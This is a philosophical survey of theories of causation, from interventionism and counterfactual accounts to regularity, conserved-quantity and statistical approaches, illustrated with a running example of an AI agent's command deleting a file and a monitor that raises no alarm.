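James Woodward, the philosopher who did most to develop interventionism, accepts the circle. Interventionists hold that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the conditions that Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock place on an intervention I:

- **M1.** I alone determines X, so X's usual causes no longer affect it.
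- **M2.** I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
- **M3.** I does not itself result from something that affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- **M4.** I leaves Y's other causes as they were, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

M2 deals with placebo effects. If being given a pill cheers patients up and this speeds their recovery, then recovery will be correlated with taking the pill even if its drug does nothing.

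All four conditions use causal terms, but none requires us to know already whether X causes Y. An engineer can block the agent's delete command with a switch that she knows has no other connection to the file, and then see whether the file survives. She uses some causal facts to discover another, as all experiments do, so her reasoning is not viciously circular.

That is a good defence of experiments, but it doesn't reduce causation to non-causal facts. To explain what makes it true that the switch has no other connection to the file, we appeal to further interventions, and so to further causal facts. Woodward (2015) doesn't claim a reduction, since he presents interventionism as a contribution to methodology and not as a theory of what causation is. Strandin, in *Higher seminar in the philosophy of science*, agrees that the theory can't succeed as a conceptual analysis and proposes restating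 it so that nobody mistakes it for one.

In 1993, Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. By this definition, a falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't cause it, because pushing the needle down would not bring about a storm. They argued that the definition is not circular because everyone has known since childhood what it is like to do one thing and thereby achieve another. We can explain what "bringing about" means by pointing to this experience, without already having the concept of a cause.

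The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that free action is not enough. Someone could look up the air pressure and freely choose to set a barometer's needle to match. The needle would still predict the storm without causing it. A doctor can also freely give a useless pill and produce a placebo effect. We could exclude these cases by adding M2 and M3, but those are causal conditions.

Menzies and Price also had to explain causes that nobody can control, such as the friction between continental plates that caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. They said the plates resemble models that seismologists can manipulate, but such models often fail to scale up. A model is relevant only if the same causal processes operate in it as in the earth, so the resemblance is itself causal. The experience of acting may well explain how people acquire the concept, but it doesn't define causation in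 non-causal terms.

### Actual causes without interventions

Logicians have tried to remove interventions from the formal definitions. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that Halpern's definition of an actual cause can be stated using only counterfactuals of Lewis's type. It describes a possible world by which basic statements are true there and by a "causal base", a set of formulas that must hold in that world. World 1 is at least as close to ours as World 2 if it keeps every formula of our causal base that World 2 keeps and changes only facts that World 2 also changes. A small miracle is then a minimal change to the causal base.

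In the file example, the causal base contains the equations for DA, DB and L. It also needs formulas linking A and B to background conditions, such as the instructions that the agent received. Suppose that the agent had not issued its command, although those background conditions were the same. The formula for A has to go. Two of the closest worlds are these:

| | Formulas dropped | Facts changed | Is the file lost? |
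|---|---|---|---|
| The job removes the file | A | A, DA, DB | yes |
| The job leaves the file alone | A, DB | A, DA, L | no |

The first world keeps more of the causal base but changes a fact, DB, that the second leaves alone, so neither is closer than the other. Therefore, if the agent had not issued its command, the file *might* have survived. To suppose that the job had not been scheduled, we need to drop only the formula for B and change only the fact B, and the file is lost in every closest world.

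Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues prove that this works in general, provided that no variable is a cause of itself through some chain. Something is an actual cause of an outcome if and only if three conditions hold:

- It actually happened.
- If every part of it had been different, with the background conditions the same, the outcome might not have occurred.
- If we set any smaller part of it in any way, again with the background conditions the same, the outcome would still have occurred.

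Halpern's definition requires a search for facts to hold fixed. Here the word "might" replaces that search, because DB stays at 0 in one of the tied worlds.

This removes interventions, but the causal base still encodes causal facts. In the barometer example, let P mean that the pressure is low, R that the barometer reads low and S that there is a storm. If the base contains "R if and only if P" and "S if and only if P", then P is a background condition. We hold it fixed when we suppose that the barometer had read high, so the storm still comes and the barometer is not a cause. If we instead write the first formula as "P if and only if R" and add a background condition that determines R, the pressure is no longer a background condition. The storm might then not have come if the barometer had read high, so the barometer counts as a cause. The two versions of the first formula are logically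 equivalent, so to know which to write, we have to know that the pressure determines the reading and not the reverse.

Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues claim only that the definition doesn't need interventions, and they are right. But they read the symbol for membership of the base as "it is causally relevant that", so their result translates one causal formalism into another. Lewis wanted to define the similarity relation without any causal information.

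### Counterfactual spaces

In *Counterfactual spaces*, Park, Yang and Icard (2026) separate counterfactuals from interventions more thoroughly. Pearl's hierarchy puts counterfactuals above interventions, so any theory of counterfactuals includes a theory of interventions. Park and colleagues instead treat the two as independent additions to ordinary probability theory.

Their basic object is a set of pairs of outcomes, one for the actual world and one for an imagined world, with a single probability distribution over the pairs. The distribution determines how much the two worlds share. They can be independent, so that learning about one gives no information about the other, synchronised, so that corresponding events happen in both or in neither, or anywhere in between. Structural causal models require all the background conditions to be the same in both worlds, which is only one option here.

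Suppose the owner knows that the job was scheduled on her server, and that four servers in five have such a job whether or not an agent deletes anything. She considers a world in which the agent didn't delete her file. If that world keeps the job's actual schedule, the file is certainly lost there too. If its schedule is drawn independently, the probability of loss is 80%.

The framework also covers counterfactuals that don't involve interventions. If a student skips a revision class and fails the exam, we can ask whether she would have passed if someone had *forced* her to attend, or if someone had *observed* her attending. The answers can differ, because a student who attends by choice may also have studied more at home. Park and colleagues can represent the question about observed attendance without any causal information. For forced attendance, they add causal kernels, which give the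 probabilities of everything else after someone sets any group of variables to any values. They specify these kernels separately rather than deriving them from the original probabilities.

So counterfactuals in this broad sense do not presuppose causation. But defining causation in terms of them requires saying which distribution over pairs is right. To get the usual verdict on the file, we have to synchronise whether the job was scheduled but not whether it removed the file. Either choice is mathematically possible, and the usual reason for treating the two differently is a causal one, that the agent's deletion affects whether the job removed the file but not whether it was scheduled.

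### Are counterfactuals in the map or the territory?

John Wentworth's post *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* discusses a simple circuit example in which the direction of causation seems to depend on how we look at it. A 1,000-ohm resistor connected to a one-volt supply carries a current of one milliamp, and an engineer would say that the voltage causes the current. If we instead connect the resistor to a source that supplies a constant one milliamp, it is in the same state, with one volt across it, but the engineer would say that the current causes the voltage.

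Wentworth answers that the circuits differ in what would happen if we changed something. If we put in a 2,000-ohm resistor, the voltage supply keeps the voltage at one volt and the current halves, while the current source keeps the current at one milliamp and the voltage doubles. He argues that these counterfactuals are facts about the territory (the world) and not only about the map (our model of it), because we can swap the resistor.

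A commenter objected that unless somebody swaps the resistor, the word "can" is itself counterfactual, so the account grounds one counterfactual in another. Wentworth accepted the objection and concluded that counterfactuals are ultimately in the map, meaning our model of the world, rather than in the territory. He added that this leaves less room for choice than it seems to, because a map has to match the territory to be useful. Another reader wanted to drop counterfactuals about the past and ask only what will happen if we do something in a similar set-up. That works for engineers planning their next test, but it doesn't answer the owner of the lost file, who is asking about something that has already happened.

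Wentworth may have conceded too much. The two supplies contain different components, and that difference is in the territory whether or not anyone swaps anything. A constant current source is typically a voltage supply with a feedback controller that adjusts the voltage until the current is right. The components and the laws of physics largely determine what a new resistor would do. But they don't explain why we should imagine the supply staying the same while the resistor changes, which takes us back to the first premise of the circularity argument.

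Some people on LessWrong, the forum that hosted this discussion, defend the more radical claim that we can understand counterfactuals only from within counterfactual thinking. If other possible worlds are not real places, they argue, then counterfactuals are at least partly a human construction, which we justify by how useful it is. But to judge whether a way of thinking is useful, we have to imagine adopting it or another one in various circumstances, which is already counterfactual reasoning. One reply is that we may need counterfactuals to *justify* counterfactual reasoning without needing them to say what counterfactuals *mean*. We also use logic to defend logic, and few people conclude that we can't state its rules. The radical claim therefore doesn't refute an account like Albert and Loewer's, which tries to say what makes counterfactuals true.

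### Counterfactuals about deterministic programs

The examples so far have assumed that it was possible for the agent not to delete the file. If the agent is a deterministic program, its code and inputs determine its output as the rules of arithmetic determine a sum, so it is logically impossible for the same program with the same inputs to do anything else. Lewis's miracles, by contrast, break only the laws of nature. Lewis's account makes every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent trivially true. It would therefore be true that if the program had returned something else, the file would have survived, and also that it would have been lost.

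The 5-and-10 problem shows how this can affect a program's decisions. A program has to choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It has access to its own code and the rules of the situation, and it chooses by proving statements about what it gets if it takes each bill. Let S be the statement "if the program takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets nothing". Suppose the program looks for a proof of S, takes the five if it finds one, and otherwise takes the ten.

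1. Suppose that there is a proof of S. Given enough time, the program finds it and takes the five.
2. The program then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The program does not take the ten. In ordinary logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. The program's proof system can carry out this reasoning itself.
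5. According to Löb's theorem, a system of this type that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
6. So the program finds a proof of S and takes the five.

The program never takes the ten, so the sentence it proved, "if it takes the ten, it gets nothing", is true as a material conditional. The mistake was to treat that sentence as a counterfactual. A different search order could avoid the mistake, but the program's choice would then depend on that order rather than on the money.

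Conditional probabilities don't solve the problem. If the program assigns probability 1 to taking the five, then the probability of any result given that it takes the ten is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by zero. Intervening gives the right answer, since if we replace the program's output with "take the ten" and leave the rest of the model alone, the program gets $10. But the model then describes a program whose output differs from what its code produces.

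We can naturally get a possible antecedent by supposing either that the computer malfunctioned and did not carry out the program's instruction, or that it was running different code. In functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. To apply the theory, we instead keep the code fixed and work out what would follow if it returned something else. That requires an account of counterfactuals with logically impossible antecedents, and nobody has yet given a satisfactory one.

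The choice affects what counts as a cause. Suppose two machines run identical copies of the agent on identical inputs, and both send a command to delete the same file at the same instant. If the first machine had malfunctioned, the second would still have deleted the file, so the first machine's command was not a but-for cause of the loss. If the program had been different, neither machine would have sent the command and the file would have survived. The two machines never communicate, so we can't use a signal between them to decide whether to hold the second machine's command fixed when we ask what would have happened if "the agent" had refrained.

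## Causation as regularity or physical process

A theory of causation that does not rely on what would have happened otherwise does not need to specify which facts to hold fixed. The two main kinds are regularity theories, which base causation on patterns connecting types of events, and process theories, which base it on a physical connection between the particular cause and the particular effect.

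### From Hume to the NESS test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) sets out the three conditions in Hume's definition of causation. A cause comes before its effect. It is next to its effect in space and time, directly or through a chain of neighbouring events. Whenever an event like the cause occurs, an event like the effect follows. None of these conditions mentions causation, so the definition is a reduction in the strict sense.

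Hume later added "in other words" that if the first object had not existed, the second would not have either, but this is a different idea from regularity. In the file example, losses always follow commands like the agent's, yet this file would have been lost even without the command.

The definition leaves out some causes and lets in some things that aren't causes. A giant meteor presumably killed the dinosaurs, but their extinction can't regularly follow giant meteors because it happened only once. Cocks crow before every sunrise without causing it. Mill answered the second problem by requiring the regularity to be a law of nature. On the view that Mill began and Frank Ramsey and Lewis developed, laws are the regularities in the system of true statements that best balances simplicity and information. That system wouldn't include the regularity between cockcrow and sunrise, though what counts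 as the best balance may depend partly on us.

J. L. Mackie dealt with the fact that one event is rarely enough for another. A short circuit burns a house down only if there is oxygen and no sprinkler system, and an arsonist can burn it down without a short circuit. Mackie therefore wrote regularities as lists of alternative sets of conditions, such as

(C₁ and C₂) or D₁ if and only if E.

Here C₁ is not sufficient for E, but C₁ and C₂ together are, and neither is redundant. The pair isn't necessary, because D₁ is also sufficient. C₁ is therefore an INUS condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. It is a cause of E on a particular occasion if C₁ and C₂ are both present.

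Richard Wright's NESS test, which is influential in legal theory, similarly defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The agent's deletion of the file passes because it was sufficient for the loss by itself. Unfortunately, the scheduled job seems to pass too. Whenever somebody has scheduled such a job, the file is gone by five past twelve, because either the job deletes it or something else already has.

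Wright avoids this by requiring *causal* sufficiency, which means that the conditions must satisfy a causal law at every step leading to the outcome. The job can lead to the loss only by removing the file, and the law for that step applies only if the agent has not already removed it. So, of the two, only the agent is a cause. This is the usual verdict, and reaching it doesn't require imagining that anything happened differently.

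Wright's test does worse if the agent leaves the file alone and the job removes it. The agent's inaction was a necessary part of the set of conditions that was sufficient for the job to remove the file, and the removal was sufficient for the loss. Because Wright allows causes to form chains, the test counts the agent's inaction as a cause of the loss.

### Regularities between effects of a common cause

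Suppose the agent's software writes a line to a log whenever it issues a delete command, just before the file disappears. A test mode writes the same line without deleting anything. Let G mean that the line appears and T that the test mode is on, so that

G if and only if A or T,
L if and only if A or B.

If the log line appears (G) and the test mode is off (not T), the agent must have issued its command, so the file is lost. The set {G, not T} is therefore sufficient for the loss, and G is a necessary element of it. If a set is sufficient whenever the loss follows from it and true regularities, the log line caused the loss.

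Mackie found the same problem in his own theory. Factory hooters in Manchester sound at five o'clock, just before workers in London go home, and his theory counts the hooters as a cause of the Londoners' leaving. He proposed that a cause must also be fixed at some time when its effect is still open, but he did not think this worked. Wright can reply that no causal law leads from log lines to lost files. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his account is reductive only if somebody can reduce causal laws.

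Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May found a better solution in 2001, which Michael Baumgartner developed further. They remove superfluous alternatives as well as superfluous conditions. The following regularity is true:

L if and only if (G and not T) or A or B.

We can delete "G and not T" and the regularity stays true. We can't delete A instead, because if the agent issues a command while the test mode is on and there is no job, the file is lost even though "G and not T" is false. Only "A or B" remains, so the log line is not a cause. Baumgartner and Falk's *Boolean Difference-Making* states the general principle that only patterns from which nothing can be removed track causation.

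This solves the problem without any causal premise, but only because the test mode is a second possible source of the log line. Without the test mode, the line and the command always occur together, and "G or B" fits the losses just as well as "A or B". The file example contains a pair like this, since DA = A. The pattern doesn't determine whether the command caused the removal or the removal caused the command.

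We could look for another cause of DA to break the tie. But to apply Baumgartner's theory to preemption, we have to assume the model is already complete, since without DA and DB the job looks like a cause too. Andreas and Günther concluded that such a theory can be reductive or apply to the standard cases, but not both. Time order would settle the direction in the file example, but using it would rule out backward causation by definition.

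### Andreas and Günther's definitions

Holger Andreas and Mario Günther have proposed seven definitions of an actual cause. Andreas and Günther (2024), in *A Regularity Theory of Causation*, aim to reduce causation to particular facts and norms. They call their latest definition, from 2025, "factual difference-making". Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, restates its conditions for a structural causal model. C is a cause of E if both occurred and we can keep some of the actual facts and some of the equations so that:

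1. What we keep leaves open whether C occurred and whether E occurred.
2. Keeping any further fact would settle at least one of these.
3. If we add C, and let the facts we kept stand without their equations, E follows.
4. We have kept the equation for everything downstream of C.
5. Every fact we dropped, including C itself, is more "deviant" than its opposite. This does not apply to facts upstream or downstream of C.

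By default, an event is more deviant than its absence, but an absence that violates a norm is more deviant than the event.

In the file example, we keep all the equations and the fact that the job did not remove the file (DB = 0). Then either the agent issued its command and the file is lost, or the agent issued no command, nobody scheduled the job, and the file survives. If we add that the agent issued its command, the loss follows, so the command is a cause. If we instead add that the job was scheduled, dropping the equation for DB but keeping DB = 0, we cannot infer whether the file is lost, because we have not specified whether the agent acted. So the job is not a cause.

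There is a good reason for the fifth condition. If a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned, the equations have the same form as in overdetermination, because the antidote and the absence of poison are each sufficient for the drinker's survival. Yet the antidote doesn't seem to cause the survival. Andreas and Günther avoid counting it as a cause by treating the absence of poison as normal.

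But the condition also gives odd results. To count the agent's command as a cause, we had to drop the fact that somebody scheduled the job. If company rules had required that job, failing to schedule it would have been the deviant option. The fifth condition would then fail, and the definition would imply that the agent's command did not cause the loss. It is hard to accept that a rule about a job that removed nothing could determine whether the agent caused the loss. Beckers makes this objection with a trainee surgeon who removes a bullet while a supervisor stands ready to operate if the trainee loses her nerve. The supervisor ought to be ready, so the definition implies that the trainee's operation did not cause the patient to survive.

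### The equivalence proofs

Andreas and Günther present factual difference-making as an alternative to counterfactual theories. To test whether C caused E, one leaves open whether either occurred, then adds C and checks whether E follows, instead of supposing that C did not occur. In their regularity theory, the test is whether C belongs to a minimal set of actual conditions sufficient for E. In his June 2026 paper, Beckers proves that the latest definition can be written in terms of counterfactuals, factual difference-making or regularity.

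The regularity version replaces the first two conditions with the requirement that what we keep does not guarantee E, but would if we kept any further fact. This is equivalent to the original version. Everything we keep is true of the actual case, in which C and E both occurred, so it can't imply that either failed to occur. Leaving C and E open therefore just means guaranteeing neither. By the third condition, C together with what we keep guarantees E, so if what we keep guaranteed C, it would guarantee E as well. This means that if it doesn't guarantee E, it doesn't guarantee C either, and the two versions of the first condition agree. The same reasoning applies to any larger set of facts, so the two versions of the second condition agree too.

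The counterfactual version requires that what we keep does not guarantee E when we add "not C", the supposition that C did not occur, but would if we also kept any further fact. The proof uses a result from *Factual Difference-Making is Equivalent to a Counterfactual Theory* (Ackermans 2025) that we never need to keep the equation for C. If what we keep guarantees E, it still does when we add "not C". Conversely, suppose it guarantees E when we add "not C". By the third condition, it also guarantees E when we add C. Since C either occurred or did not, what we keep guarantees E by itself.

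The match with the published regularity theory is not quite exact. *A Regularity Theory of Causation* applies the deviancy condition to C and to dropped facts that have no equation, while the fifth condition above also covers some facts that have equations. Andreas and Günther revised their wording after finding a counterexample, and the proof works only if both definitions use the revised wording.

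With that qualification, the proofs show that no example can favour one of these three versions over the others. This undermines Andreas and Günther's main argument for thinking of causes as factual difference-makers, which is that their theory gives better verdicts. But the proofs don't show that all regularity and counterfactual theories are equivalent. Halpern's modified definition, for example, still disagrees with all three versions about overdetermination, because the three versions count each event as a cause by itself.

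A defender could also say that two definitions may give the same verdicts but explain them differently. Beckers grants the general point but replies that Andreas and Günther have not said how the explanations differ. Ackermans thinks the formal definition leaves the metaphysics open, because we can read a model's equations as regularities or as summaries of counterfactuals. That seems right, since all three versions start from the same directed equations, which a reduction would still have to explain.

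Andreas and Günther do not seem to have replied in print to Beckers's proofs. In *Factual Difference-Making*, a talk given in January 2026, Günther still presented the theory as an alternative to counterfactual ones. Their most relevant argument is in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, which objects that counterfactual theories depend on causally impossible combinations of events, such as a scheduled job that finds the file but does not remove it. This is a fair objection to some theories but not to Beckers's version. In the file example, his version supposes that the agent did not act and the job removed nothing, but it leaves open whether anybody scheduled the job. If nobody did, the file can stay on the server without any of the server's rules being broken.

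### Conserved quantities

Process theories start from physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes*, their main task is to distinguish causal processes, such as a billiard ball crossing a table, from pseudo-processes, such as a moving shadow or spot of light. Wesley Salmon's first test was whether a process can transmit a mark. A scratched ball carries its scratch along, but a white spot of light sweeping across a wall turns red only where red glass is held against the wall.

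Whether something *can* transmit a mark depends on what would happen if someone marked it. Froeyman argues in *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories* that Salmon's theory therefore collapses into a counterfactual one. Dowe also objected, in *Wesley Salmon's Process Theory of Causality and the Conserved Quantity Theory*, that Salmon's theory was circular and too vague at a crucial point.

Phil Dowe's alternative uses conserved quantities, such as energy, momentum and electric charge, whose total does not change in a closed system. He defines a causal process as the path through space and time of an object that possesses a conserved quantity. A causal interaction occurs when such paths meet and the objects exchange some of that quantity. Salmon (1994), in *Causality without Counterfactuals*, drastically revised his theory, relying heavily on Dowe's proposals. He later accepted conserved quantities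 but still thought a process must transmit the quantity, not merely possess it.

This works well for the file. The agent's command travels as electrical signals to the storage device and changes the physical record of where the file is. When the job runs a minute later, it finds no such record and changes nothing there. The usual verdict therefore follows from what happened on the machine. The verdict would be the same if the job ran only a millisecond after the command, which was a difficult case for Lewis's theory of influence.

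However, exchanging energy is too weak a condition for causation. A backup program that read the file at 11:59 also exchanged energy with the storage device, but it didn't contribute to the loss. To exclude it, we need to know which exchanges made a difference to whether the file survived, and Dowe's definitions don't specify this. They also don't give causation a direction. When two billiard balls collide, one gains the momentum that the other loses, and the conservation law also holds if we run the collision backwards.

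Froeyman argues that the conserved-quantity theory amounts to David Fair's older physicalist theory, which identified causation with the transfer of energy or momentum. The conserved-quantity theory could still succeed in reducing causation to physics, even if this makes it less original.

### A monitor that raises no alarm

Suppose now that there is no scheduled job, but a monitoring system can detect an agent's attempt to delete a file and raise an alarm that blocks the deletion. The agent issues its command, no alarm sounds, and the file is lost. The missing alarm is an omission and has no energy or momentum to pass on, so on Dowe's theory it did not cause the loss.

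Ned Hall proposed in 2004 that "cause" covers two relations. One is dependence, in the but-for sense, and the other is production, in which one event helps to generate another through a continuous chain of events. In the original file example, the agent's deletion produced the loss, but the loss would have happened without it. Here the loss depended on the monitor's silence, which did not produce it.

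Two further cases are useful for comparison. In one, the alarm sounds and saves the file. In the other, somebody disables the monitor beforehand and the file is lost. The accounts give these answers:

| | Did the silence cause the loss? | Did the alarm cause the file to survive? | Did disabling the monitor cause the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | yes | yes | yes |
| NESS | yes | yes | yes |
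| Andreas and Günther | only if the silence broke a norm | only if staying silent would not have broken one | yes |
| Conserved quantities | no | no | no |

Andreas and Günther's answers follow from the requirement that a cause be deviant. Like Halpern's appeal to what is normal, this requirement excludes people who had no duty to act as causes. But if the monitor was supposed to sound the alarm, a working alarm is normal and so did not cause the file to survive. Under a single norm, we cannot say both that the silence caused the loss and that the alarm would have caused the file to survive. Most people would want to say both about a monitor installed for this purpose.

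Dowe accepts that omissions and preventions matter, but he doesn't count them as genuine causation. On his account, the alarm prevented the loss if it interacted with a process that would have caused the loss had the alarm not sounded. For the silent monitor, we similarly have to say that an alarm would have prevented the loss. Both claims are counterfactuals about causal processes. Dowe can still define causation itself physically, but an engineer who wants to know whether the monitor's failure mattered has to consider what would have happened if the monitor had worked.

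Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that many ordinary causes work by removing an obstacle, as disabling a monitor does. In many guns, pulling the trigger moves a catch that was holding back a spring, and the energy that fires the bullet comes from the spring and the gunpowder, not from the finger. If production is the only real causation, then disabling a monitor doesn't cause the resulting loss, even though the loss depends on it, and pulling the trigger of such a gun doesn't cause the victim's death.

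## Causal order inferred from independence

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach looked for the direction of causation in statistical patterns of which events depend on which, and under what conditions. Conserved quantities don't determine that direction, and regularities don't always determine it.

### The common cause principle

Reichenbach's principle appeared in 1956, after his death. Suppose that two events X and Y occur together more often than they would by chance, so that P(X and Y) > P(X)P(Y). Then X causes Y, or Y causes X, or some earlier event Z causes both. A common cause Z must satisfy four conditions:

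- P(X and Y | Z) = P(X | Z) P(Y | Z)
- P(X and Y | not Z) = P(X | not Z) P(Y | not Z)
- P(X | Z) > P(X | not Z)
- P(Y | Z) > P(Y | not Z)

The two equations mean that once we know whether Z occurred, X gives no further information about Y. In such cases, Reichenbach said that Z "screens off" X from Y.

Reichenbach's example was a touring theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) assumes that the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and that each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on the others. Each actor is therefore ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. The correlation disappears when the tainted nights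 and the clean nights are considered separately.

The principle has several apparent counterexamples. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so high values tend to occur in the same years, although neither affects the other and they share no obvious cause. The usual reply is that successive years are not independent samples from a stable distribution, so this is not a correlation in the relevant sense. That reply may exclude too much, because the theatre company's nights aren't independent samples either. An actor who is sick one night is often still sick the next.

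Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process makes a useful chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant exactly when it makes the chemical. Given that the process runs, the two appear together with probability 0.8, not the 0.64 that screening off would require. Clark Glymour objected that nobody has found such a factory. This is a good defence of the screening-off principle as a generalisation about our world, but it does not help someone who wants to define causation by screening off, because a definition should also cover factories that we can only imagine. Gebharter (2020), in *A new proposal how to handle counterexamples to Markov causation*, suggests that the chemical and the pollutant have a special non-causal dependence, and represents it separately.

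### Chains, forks and colliders

Most current methods use a more general principle, the causal Markov condition. It applies to a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no loops. The graph must include every common cause of any two of its variables. The condition is that each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of all the other variables that it does not affect. Equivalently,

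P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ),

where paᵢ again stands for the values of the direct causes.

The Markov condition implies independences but never dependences. To infer causes from data, researchers usually add faithfulness, the assumption that the only independences in the data are those that the Markov condition implies. Suppose that X and Y are each directly connected to Z but not to each other. There are three kinds of structure:

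| Structure | Are X and Y independent? | Are they independent given Z? |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: X → Z → Y | no | yes |
| Fork: X ← Z → Y | no | yes |
| Collider: X → Z ← Y | yes | no |

In the file example, the agent's command and the scheduled job form a collider with the loss. Suppose the agent issues its command on half of a large set of servers, and somebody has independently scheduled the job on half of them. Across all the servers, the agent is equally likely to have acted whether or not the job was scheduled. Among the servers that lost the file, the agent acted on two thirds overall, but on all of those without the job and only half of those with it. Neither a chain nor a fork produces this pattern, so we can infer, without an experiment or information about timing, that the agent and the job both influence the loss.

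Chains and forks, by contrast, look the same in the data. For a chain, the joint probability is P(x)P(z | x)P(y | z), and for a fork it is P(z)P(x | z)P(y | z). These are equal because P(x)P(z | x) and P(z)P(x | z) both equal P(x, z). Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent.

With only two correlated variables, there is no independence to use. We described the theatre company's nights by starting with the food and giving the leading lady's chance of illness when it is tainted and when it isn't. We could also start with her illness, on 17% of nights, and say that the food is tainted on 47% of the nights when she is ill and 2.4% of the others. Both descriptions give the same probability to every combination of food and illness. More variables don't necessarily help. Janzing and Steudel (2009), in *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic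 information theory*, note that for n variables there are n! graphs that fit every possible distribution, one for each ordering of the variables. For ten variables, that is over 3.6 million graphs.

Faithfulness can also fail. The usual defence is that an extra independence would require an exact coincidence between mechanisms, which has probability zero if nature chooses each mechanism separately from a smooth distribution. But people often design mechanisms to fit together, and backups are an example. Suppose that somebody has scheduled the job on every server. The agent's command removes the file, but it also stops the job from removing it, and these two influences cancel exactly. Every server loses the file whether or not the agent acts, so faithfulness would lead us to conclude that the agent has no influence on the loss. Preemption therefore causes trouble here too, as it did for the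 but-for test. (Variables that are fixed functions of others, like DA, also create extra independences, which is one motivation for factored sets.)

Even when the method works, it finds tendencies and not the actual cause of one owner's loss.

### Causal links between single objects

People also infer causes from single objects. If two companies sell T-shirts with the same elaborate pattern, we assume that one copied the other or that both copied a third. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) builds a theory of such inferences by replacing probabilities with description lengths.

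The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it on some fixed general-purpose computer. A million zeros have low complexity, whereas a typical sequence of a million coin flips has no description much shorter than itself. The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

which is the number of bits we save by describing them together. This and the equations below hold only up to a constant that depends on the choice of computer but not on the strings.

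Janzing and Schölkopf's causal principle is that if I(x : y) is well above zero, then x influenced y, y influenced x, or something else influenced both. Their algorithmic Markov condition extends this to graphs whose variables are single strings. Given the shortest description of its direct causes, each string shares no information with the strings that it doesn't affect. Equivalently, the shortest description of all the strings together has the length

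K(x₁, …, xₙ) = K(x₁ | pa₁\*) + … + K(xₙ | paₙ\*),

where the star marks a shortest description. They derived the condition from a model in which a short program computes each string from its direct causes and an extra input, and the extra inputs share no information with each other.

Whether a link is significant depends on the background knowledge. Any two human genomes share a great deal of information, so to find out whether two people are close relatives, we have to look at what their genomes share beyond what all human genomes have in common. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026), a study of self-reproduction, applies the condition to patterns of cells in simple simulated worlds.

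In the file example, the loss is a single bit, far too little to share a significant amount of information with anything. But if the server's deletion record contains a long random command number that also appears in the agent's log, that one match is strong evidence of a causal link between the two records.

### Two programs that print the digits of pi

Suppose two computers at opposite ends of the universe each print the binary digits of pi. An observer who hasn't worked out the next digit gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each. She is certain that the two computers will agree, so she gives a probability of one half to both printing 0, rather than the one quarter that independence would imply. The outputs are correlated for her, even though neither computer influences the other and they may have no common cause.

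Jonathan Richens, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, replied that the matching digits of pi are not a statistical correlation. A deterministic program prints its output with probability 1, so the probability that both programs print what they do is 1 × 1, as independence requires. We also cannot treat successive digits as repeated samples, because they are not independent draws from one distribution. If both programs instead print the same string of random bits, their outputs are correlated, but then somebody must have generated the bits and sent them to both computers, which is a common cause.

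Richens is right about the frequencies that statisticians study, but his reply excludes too much. Suppose that two computers each print a string of a thousand bits, once, and the strings are identical and look random. We have only one sample, and we could describe each computer as certain to print what it printed, so by the same reasoning there is no statistical correlation. Yet a common source is almost certain. Algorithmic mutual information gives the expected answer both here and for the digits of pi. The random-looking strings share about a thousand bits of information, while two copies of the digits of pi share very little, because a short program can print them. Janzing and Schölkopf use two people who both write down pi as an example of a match that needs no common cause.

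This still doesn't explain the observer's own uncertainty. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes calculators on Mars and Venus that are both about to multiply 123 by 456. Even someone who knows the full physical state of both may not know the answer, and when she learns that one displays 56,088, she will expect the same from the other. By the Markov condition, the two displays should be independent given the initial states she already knows. Algorithmic information doesn't reproduce the correlation in her beliefs, because Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program, not its running time, so the calculators' outputs contain no new information given their programs and inputs.

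To solve this, the post adds a variable to the graph for the result of the multiplication, with arrows to both displays. The new graph represents her beliefs well, and it may be the right tool for an agent deciding what to do when copies of it are running elsewhere. But nobody can intervene on the product of 123 and 456, so these arrows don't represent causal influence in the interventionist's sense. The Markov condition is plausible for physical frequencies, but not for the beliefs of someone who hasn't finished calculating.

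### Independence of cause and mechanism

Janzing and Schölkopf's framework can sometimes also find the direction between two variables, which independence tests alone cannot. If X causes Y, one can picture a source that produces values of X with distribution P(X) and a machine that turns each value into a value of Y according to P(Y | X). If nobody designed the source and the machine to fit each other, their descriptions should share no information. Calculating P(Y) and P(X | Y) from the same data gives a source and a machine for the opposite direction, and their descriptions often share information.

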